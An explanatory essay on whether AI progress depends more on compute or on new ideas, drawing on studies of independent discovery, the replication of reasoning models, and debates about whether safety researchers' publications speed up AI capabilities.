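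For each year, they picked out the most distinctive words in every abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly attention was spread over them. The coefficient is 0 when every word gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Inequality in citations also rose. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 to over 55 per cent, and 54 per cent of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI.

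Lu and colleagues also tracked ideas over time, counting any noun that appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years as an idea. New ideas surged after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, then became less common. Each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field could keep in use, but the number in use later fell below that ceiling, more steeply after the Transformer than after AlexNet. They argue that a successful approach uses up the variety of ideas researchers would have drawn on to build its successor. Neural networks themselves were a minority interest for decades before they became dominant.

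A noun is a crude proxy for an idea, because many different methods can share the word "attention" and a new training technique may need no new word. The data also cover all of computer science and leave out unpublished work at companies. AI produced more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than other subfields of computer science did. Lu and colleagues say it is too early to draw firm conclusions about the period since 2022.

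The narrowing itself is probably real, because it also appears when measured with a different method. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers and found that computer science papers were becoming more alike, while physics and mathematics papers were not. It attributes the growing similarity to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

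This doesn't show that there would be too few ideas. A small group may be enough to sustain a new approach, and a smaller share of a much larger field can still be a lot of people. Sutton's work on continual learning, for example, is outside the mainstream. But an approach that few people have worked on hasn't had the Transformer's years of tuning and software development, so it may do badly in early comparisons even if it is better in the long run. If compute growth slowed suddenly, researchers might need several years to develop such alternatives to the same standard.

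### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week delay in pre-training and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

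The main reason is that staff and existing AI systems can keep improving methods during the delay, and the company then uses those methods when training starts. The model also assumes that AI does a growing share of the research, so the date depends much more on how quickly research advances than on when one training run begins. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

A waiting period before using new models for research has a larger effect in the same group's modelling, because it slows the AI researchers themselves. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould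 and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Meanwhile, research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the newest one.

The equations of Whitfill and colleagues imply a larger setback from a lasting delay in training compute. With their figure of 0.95 for λ/β, training compute accounts for about half of the growth in effective compute. If training compute stayed six weeks behind schedule while research compute grew normally, progress would be about three weeks late. Anthropic may avoid a lasting delay because its supply of chips can keep growing while it waits.

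A slowdown in the supply of compute itself would be much more serious. If a company's training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, after one year the company would have half the compute it had planned, and after three years an eighth.

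## How often the same idea is found independently

An idea is replaceable if somebody else would soon have had it, so it matters how often separate groups find the same thing. The best estimates of the rate of independent discovery are only a few per cent for an average scientific paper, but the rate is much higher for important inventions. Machine learning has some striking cases of independent discovery, but nobody has a reliable rate for the field.

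### What lists of multiple discoveries can show

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that once an invention's preconditions are in place, someone will inevitably make it. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 cases, and in 1961 he argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". One of his reasons, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again.

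The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list like this shows only that multiple discovery is possible. Nobody records all the ideas that only one person had, so the 148 cases could be most inventions or a tiny fraction of them. Lists also favour famous discoveries, because historians have looked into who else was working on them.

People also disagree about what counts as the same idea. Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's list for being imprecise about this, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) uses a loose definition, counting two influential papers as versions of one discovery if both displaced the same earlier paper. It counts Franklin and Gosling's work on DNA as independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson and Crick relied on Franklin's X-ray data.

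Li and colleagues also found that, in all four datasets they examined, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than would be expected if every discovery were equally likely to be repeated. The average rate of repeated discovery is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular idea is found.

Merton thought that discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he noted that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If a funder supported only one group to avoid duplication, the discovery might not happen for a long time. He also argued that others would eventually repeat a genius's discoveries, but that this would take many scientists.

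### How often researchers are scooped

Measuring the rate requires a record of all projects, including those that came second. Scooped researchers often abandon their work, so a count of published papers misses some of these projects. Structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has an unusually good record because journals require researchers to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The data bank usually keeps the structure hidden for two to six months.

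Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find teams that had finished work on the same molecule without being able to see each other's results. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning papers.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a team was to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27 per cent, but the true figure was about 3 per cent. Researchers may therefore greatly overestimate how likely others are to find the same idea independently.

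Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, took a different approach, identifying 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cited side by side. This suggests that readers credited both papers with the same discovery. Clancy compares these studies with several others:

| Evidence | What counts as a repeated idea | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | Someone else publishes first | 2.5% of projects |
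| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams finish the same molecule before either can see the other's result | 5% of projects |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introduce the same lasting technical term in one year | 5.6% of new terms |
| Biomedical papers | Later authors repeatedly cite two papers side by side | 0.04% |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office has to decide who invented something first | 0.02% of applications |

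The last two rates are probably far too low as estimates of how often the same idea is found independently. Bikard's method can detect a pair only if both papers have enough citations and the full text of several citing papers is available. Patent disputes reach a decision only if the patent office notices the overlap.

Clancy uses the higher rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. But the 3 per cent figure for proteins covers only a few months. If the chance is 3 per cent every four months, it is about 9 per cent a year, and the chance that nobody will publish the idea within 20 years falls to 16 per cent. Both calculations assume that the chance is constant, but some proteins attract many teams and others may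 attract none.

### Important ideas have more discoverers

Protein structures that several teams found independently averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) explains this with a model in which the most promising projects attract the most competitors.

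Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable concept or made a serious attempt, as far as possible independently. For 72, or 38 per cent of the total, more than one person succeeded or came close. This rate is much higher than the rates for ordinary papers, partly because these inventions were important and partly because Potter counts efforts that were years apart.

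Competition makes an idea more replaceable only if people can see in advance that it will matter. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later. Potter is less worried because his list includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction. However, he didn't calculate a separate rate for them.

Machine-learning researchers seem to be poor at spotting such ideas early. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference, with a measure of how much each paper later changed the direction of research. The correlation was almost exactly zero. Reviewers are judging quality, not forecasting influence, but the result suggests that rivals won't always pursue the ideas that turn out to matter most.

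### Twins in machine learning

The best-known case of independent discovery in machine learning is the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a few random variables and generate new examples from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted theirs 27 days later, on 16 January 2014.

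Both teams used the same central trick. To train a network, developers calculate how its error changes with each parameter, but a random draw in the middle of the network blocks that calculation. The teams instead drew random noise ε separately and then computed the variable as z = μ + σε, where the network supplies the mean μ and the spread σ. The error can then be traced back through μ and σ. The papers differed mainly in how they derived the method and in the networks they applied it to. They came only four weeks apart, so neither team could have got the idea from the other's paper.

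People outside the large companies sometimes find the same idea as researchers inside them. In June 2023, researchers at Meta and a hobbyist who posts as kaiokendev independently found the same way to make Llama models handle longer texts. The models had learned to process up to 2,048 tokens. Dividing every position number by four fits 8,192 tokens into the same range, and the model then needs only a little extra training. Meta's team learned of the hobbyist's post just before releasing its paper.

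People remember these cases because the same idea was found more than once, so the cases have the same selection bias as the older lists. Huang took a more systematic approach, searching 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 for papers that later work had used in similar ways, and found 162 candidates, only four of them on the same topic.

The search used a technique from *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025), which had tested it on physics. The researchers checked 80 highly cited candidate papers by hand and found that 64 were part of a simultaneous discovery. In 30 of those, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, so only 34 of the 80 were independent discoveries.

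The true count for machine learning is probably still higher than four. Huang used only citations between ICLR papers, and a third of the submissions didn't fit any topic. The search would also miss papers with the same idea that appeared at different conferences, as the two variational autoencoder papers did. Secrecy hides other cases, since two companies can use the same unpublished method without either knowing.

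### Reproducing what a rival has shown

Repeating an idea after someone else has shown that it works is much easier than discovering it. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Hancock might never have started without Goodyear.

Reasoning models are the most important recent example in AI. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, in November. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, whose reported scores on mathematics tests were close to o1's.

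The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, used very similar methods. Both used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and both compared each solution's score with the average score of several attempts at the same problem, which removed the need for a second network to estimate how well the model was doing. However, DeepSeek also trained a version without first showing it any worked examples, while Moonshot trained its model on images as well as text and penalised overly long answers.

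R1 and Kimi k1.5 are good evidence that two groups can work out the same recipe separately, but much weaker evidence that either would have developed a reasoning model by January 2025 without o1. OpenAI had withheld its training method but had said that o1 used large-scale reinforcement learning and that performance kept improving with more training and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew which direction was worth a large investment.

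DeepSeek still had to work out the details. It tried two techniques that many outsiders suspected OpenAI of using, searching through a tree of possible steps and scoring each step separately, and reported that neither had worked well. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published its method for comparing several attempts, so it was already working on part of the problem. Without o1, DeepSeek might have needed a few more months or much longer, and the four-month interval can't show which.

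Distillation can make reproduction even faster. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on solutions generated by R1, and it scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The same starting model scored only 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. A follower with access to a leader's outputs can skip much of the work, although OpenAI made this harder by hiding o1's full reasoning. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later said it hadn't copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its web data might have contained text generated by OpenAI's models.

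### How far followers trail

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Both estimates predate the leading models of late 2026.

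These lags measure overall capability, so they don't show how long a single idea takes to spread. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A follower with the same methods as the leader but a fifth of its compute would be about seven months behind. The whole Chinese lag could therefore come from a shortage of chips, even if every idea spread immediately.

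The lags also occur in a world where leaders keep showing followers what works. Epoch AI notes that if breakthroughs are easy to replicate, other companies will catch up soon after one company makes them. Catching up quickly limits how long the first company keeps its advantage, but it doesn't show how soon anyone else would have made the breakthrough independently.

### Ideas that nobody else was close to

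Some ideas go unused for years even after publication. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues described diffusion models in 2015, but the method attracted little attention until 2019 and 2020, when two other groups got much better images from closely related approaches. If few people take up a published idea, there is little reason to expect that many were close to discovering it themselves.

An idea may also go unused because it depends on something else that isn't available yet. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, but building one that worked would have been almost impossible with the materials of the time. Bell Labs discovered his filing when it went to patent its own transistor in 1948. Mixture of experts was delayed in a similar way.

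No independent invention of the Transformer is well documented, but another group working on the same problem found a partial substitute. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrent networks with convolution. Like the Transformer, it could process all the words of a text at once during training, though nobody knows whether it would have scaled as well.

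The n-gram hints in the nanoGPT speedrun are a more surprising case. Counting which words tend to follow others is one of the oldest techniques in language modelling, and contestants had every reason to look for large speedups. Yet the contest ran for more than two years before anyone used the technique to set a record.

These examples are also hand-picked. Wars provide a better test because they cut off whole communities of scientists from each other. During the First World War, citations to enemy scientists' work fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics diverged. In the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked every American who might know the answer, then found that Soviet researchers had already done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy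 is unsure how much the separation held back mathematics overall, since the most important results may have crossed the border or been found on both sides.

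## What the evidence implies for one published idea

A researcher deciding whether to publish an idea needs to know what would happen if the paper never appeared. People who think little would change often conflate the claim that ideas as a whole don't limit AI progress with the claim that one idea can substitute for another.

### Two separate claims

Neither claim implies the other, and all four combinations are possible:

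| What limits progress | Would others soon have found the idea or an equal? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | SwiGLU, a component of large models that is only 1.17 times as efficient as a simpler alternative |
| Compute | No | N-gram hints in the nanoGPT speedrun, where every entrant has the same eight chips and the hints came only after more than 70 other records |
| Ideas | Yes | Chain-of-thought prompting, which needed no new training, and which GPT-3's users found before researchers at Google published it |
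| Ideas | No | A reliable method of continual learning, if Sutton is right that the field has lacked one for 40 years |

A paper can be important even when chips are scarce, because a method that halves the compute needed for training is worth as much to a company as doubling its training chips. A shortage of ideas doesn't make every paper important, since a rival may be a month from the same result.

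A shortage of research compute makes untested ideas more replaceable. If a company has a hundred promising ideas and enough chips to test ten, one more untested idea mostly takes another's place in the queue. A paper showing that a method works in large models is less replaceable, because it saves readers the compute they would have spent testing it.

### What a tenth more researchers would add

In January 2023, commenters on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* gave numerical estimates of how much researchers speed up AI. They were debating whether AI safety researchers should avoid work that also makes AI more capable. One commenter thought they should, arguing that OpenAI's work on InstructGPT had hastened ChatGPT's arrival and drawn billions of dollars into the field.

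Another commenter guessed that 10 per cent more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3 per cent, because researchers get in each other's way and compute matters too. If a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and completely ignored the side effects, they would add less than 1 per cent, since they aren't trying to speed anything up. Over a year, 3 per cent is about 11 days and 1 per cent is less than four days.

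The commenter was almost certainly Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reply mentions the commenter's early work on human feedback, and Christiano made much the same argument under his own name that month in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

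The 3 per cent looks reasonable against the economic models. Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 implies that 10 per cent more labour speeds up algorithmic progress by about 5 per cent (1.1^0.55 = 1.054). Greenblatt also discounts for duplicated effort, counting ten times as many people as about three times the labour, which reduces the speed-up to 2.7 per cent.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It fitted a production function to five decades of AI research output and put the labour exponent at 0.8, which implies a speed-up of about 8 per cent. However, it lacked good data on the share of the world's computing power used for AI research. All these calculations cover only research. Growth in training compute also contributes to capability, so the effect on overall progress should be smaller.

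### The dispute over safety researchers' ideas

Someone replying to Christiano objected that some of the most valuable ideas come from people concerned with safety, such as Christiano's own work on human feedback. They suggested that interpretability might be the next example, citing a December 2022 paper on H3, a language-model architecture whose designers had used test tasks from interpretability research.

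Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many ideas more interesting than making networks bigger, but he thought most of them had little to do with progress. Capabilities researchers also have many such ideas, and in his view the field persistently overrates them compared with spending more on scale. Where people concerned with safety had accelerated AI, he thought they had done so almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They had done this deliberately, not as a side effect of safety research.

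H3 doesn't settle the matter, because research can inspire one architecture without improving the leading models. Another participant, who wanted safety researchers to be more careful about side effects, couldn't name any leading model that interpretability research had made more accurate. Still, the objection exposes a limit of Christiano's estimate, since a group that adds less than 1 per cent in a typical year could occasionally produce one idea that matters far more.

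RLHF is the obvious published idea to consider. A critic of Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF by then, and the critic didn't count it because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

Christiano answered that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT had its impact mainly because it was designed as a conversational assistant, was easy for the public to access, and came out before people had realised how good language models had become. They would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have done "this or something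 else equally good" anyway.

RLHF was replaceable if a substitute would have worked nearly as well, even though nobody outside this circle of researchers was about to use RLHF. The critic's point about other labs is therefore weaker than it looks, but it is evidence against the view that everyone was about to have the same idea.

### How much time one idea gains

A simple model converts the gain from one idea into time. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, and the idea has a compute-equivalent gain of m, it moves the frontier forward by

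L = ln m / ln G years

With training compute growing about 4-fold a year and methods improving 3-fold, G, their combined yearly growth, is 12. An idea that gives a 1.2-fold improvement is worth about 27 days of progress, and one that gives a 10-fold improvement is worth about 11 months. Faster progress makes each idea worth less time. If compute grew 5-fold and methods improved 10-fold, G would be 50, and the same two ideas would be worth 17 days and seven months. If compute stopped growing while methods kept improving 3-fold, the ideas would be worth two months and just over two years.

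On an exponential curve, a method that doubles effective compute today still doubles it in ten years, but it brings every later date forward by only one doubling time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues instead that a small step forward now can bring dangerous AI much closer because progress compounds, and illustrates this with a graph. Rohin Shah replied that the graph's "small" step was as large as everything the field would otherwise achieve in a third to a half of the remaining time.

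The lead lasts only until others would have found the idea themselves. After that, methods are the same with or without the paper, and a later milestone arrives on the same date either way. The following table shows how many days earlier, on average, publication brings a milestone that would arrive in three years if nobody had the idea. It assumes that companies adopt the idea at once and that others have the same chance of finding it each year.

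| Gain from the idea | 5% chance a year that others find it | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 23 days | 3 days | Under an hour |
| 2-fold | 88 days | 14 days | 3 hours |
| 10-fold | 297 days | 59 days | 1 day |

A 1.2-fold improvement that hardly anyone else would find therefore brings the milestone forward about 20 times as much as a 10-fold improvement that rivals are about to find. The 10-fold improvement could still make its first user a lot of money before rivals find it.

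### Adoption and scale

Slow adoption reduces these figures. For example, a published method might take nine months to reach a leading model. Without the paper, a company might have found the method itself in 12 months and put it to use three months later. Publication would then give a lead of six months, not 12. Many published methods also never reach a leading model. If a method that gives a 1.2-fold gain has a one-in-ten chance of adoption, its expected lead is under three days, even before allowing for rediscovery.

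An idea's gain also overlaps with the gains from methods already in use. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was about two-thirds of what the separate gains implied, on a logarithmic scale. At that ratio, the 27 days for a 1.2-fold idea would fall to 18.

Scale-dependence, however, can increase an idea's advantage. If an idea's gain grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did, it rises about 1.5-fold a year at the usual growth in training compute. After three years, a 2-fold gain becomes about 6.5-fold, and a lead of a little over three months becomes nine months. This assumes that nobody else finds the idea, but others become more likely to find it as the gain grows.

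Some ideas may not help at all until training runs are bigger, as in the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider. A method that starts to help at ten times today's training compute would be no use for about 20 months. If someone else would have found it by then, publishing it now saves almost no time.

### Whether progress now slows progress later

The model unrealistically assumes that the idea doesn't affect the rest of the field. In the discussion of the Conjecture post, a commenter whose arguments match Christiano's thought that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Investment, chip production and training new researchers all take time, and a better method can't speed them up as much as it improves the models. Researchers will also have used up some of the easy improvements.

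A researcher from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, offered some evidence against this. In the group's preliminary data on AI and other technologies, large advances didn't appear to be followed by slower progress, but the dataset was small and the group had done no rigorous statistics. AI systems that help with research could also make a lead grow, since a better system would speed up work on the next one. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so halving the model's figures would be as speculative as doubling them.

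### Why the average idea misleads

Gundlach and colleagues traced 88 per cent of their reconstructed 3,360-fold gain to two changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction. If 100 papers had produced the whole gain in equal shares, each would have been worth about 12 days at G = 12. With the actual split, the move to Transformers would have been worth about 2.4 years, the Chinchilla correction about six months, and each of the other 98 papers about a day and a half.

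The average rate of rediscovery is misleading for the same reason. If 99 ideas are worth a day and a half each and one is worth 11 months, the average is about five days. Suppose nobody else would find the large idea, but each small one has a 90 per cent chance of being found by others. The average chance that an idea is irreplaceable is then 11 per cent. Multiplying the two averages gives a loss of half a day per missing paper, but the true average is three and a half days, nearly all of it from the one large idea. Multiplying the averages would instead overstate the loss if rivals were most likely to find the large ideas, as the research on inventions suggests they often are.

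A year can contain only a limited number of large ideas. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a 10-fold idea equals about two years of normal progress in methods. If G is also 12, all of a year's new methods together are worth about 160 days. Christiano made a similar point about ChatGPT. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the Transformer and the release of GPT-3 all affected investment in AI, and if each gets credit for most of the outcome, the credit adds up to far more than the whole outcome.

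The Conjecture researchers think the largest effects come from ideas that set a field's direction, and that these are harder to replace than Christiano supposes. In their view, the field might have concentrated on small specialised systems if GPT-2 and GPT-3 hadn't drawn attention to scaling. The slow response to GPT-3 partly supports this, since Google had the chips but did not act first. But scaling would have become easier to test as chips got cheaper, so a delay of a few years seems more likely than a permanently different path.

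The post also argues that progress slowed drastically because chain-of-thought prompting stayed within a small circle of AI Dungeon users for so long. The commenter replied that companies had discussed it internally many times and that it spread once models such as PaLM were good enough to benefit, so the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive. Wei and colleagues' finding that small models performed worse with the prompt supports the reply. However, GPT-3 was already large enough to benefit in 2020, so its users could have had better answers nearly two years earlier.

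### Whether an author can tell in advance

Authors can often recognise a minor idea. If a method gives the same modest gain at every scale, and several known alternatives do almost as well, losing it would slow the field very little.

Large ideas are harder to recognise. Most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to before mid-2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. When he and his colleague Alec Radford tried human feedback on an LSTM language model in mid-2017, the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. So even someone who believed in the approach couldn't see its value in the models of the time. Peer review is no better a guide, since reviewers' scores at a leading conference were unrelated to how much a paper later changed the field.

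Testing a method at several sizes helps, but small measurement errors can greatly change the extrapolated gain. Suppose a researcher measures a gain of 1.3 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 1.6 at 10²⁰. If the trend continues, the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, would be about 5.6. If the true gains were 1.4 and 1.5, it would be only about 2.3. Imperfect tuning could easily shift each measurement by 0.1.

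Authors also misjudge how close their rivals are. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the risk of being scooped at nine times its true level, and an author who makes the same mistake will be too quick to assume that somebody else is about to publish. Better clues are whether the idea depends on a new model or tool, and whether anyone has published something close to it. If both are true, that suggests others will reach the idea soon. An idea that researchers could have tried five years ago, but didn't, is probably less replaceable.

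### Deciding whether to publish

Someone who accepts the compute view should expect most papers to change the pace of AI very little. The decision to publish or withhold a small improvement should therefore usually depend on its other benefits, such as safer systems, better science or the author's career. The exception is a method that saves a lot of compute and that the author has already tested in large models. Companies short of chips would adopt it quickly, and those with the largest training runs might benefit most.

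If ideas are the binding constraint, a typical paper is worth more, but its value still depends on whether someone else would have written it. Publishing in a crowded area may change little. A strong result from a neglected approach matters much more, because few people could repeat it. An author worried about speeding up AI could delay publication or share the work with a limited group, which gives up less than permanent secrecy would.

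For safety research, the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* includes a rough calculation that multiplies three numbers:

- **A**, the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, between 1 and 10 per cent.
- **B**, how much they speed up capabilities compared with working on capabilities directly, about 10 per cent.
- **C**, how much worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month, about 10 times.

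The product is between 1 and 10 per cent, so the harm from side effects is 1 to 10 per cent of the benefit from safety research. After further corrections, the commenter put it nearer 1 per cent. Critics think B is much higher, often around 100 per cent. With A at 10 per cent, that would make the harm as large as the benefit.

The Conjecture researchers also warn that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher dismisses their own. The calculation already allows for this because it covers all safety researchers together. But it gives an average, and B for a single paper could be close to zero or far above 100 per cent. An author can apply C directly instead. If C is 10, a paper that brings capabilities forward by three days has to advance safety research by at least a month to be worth publishing. A 1.2-fold improvement that has a 50 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year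 brings capabilities forward by about three days.
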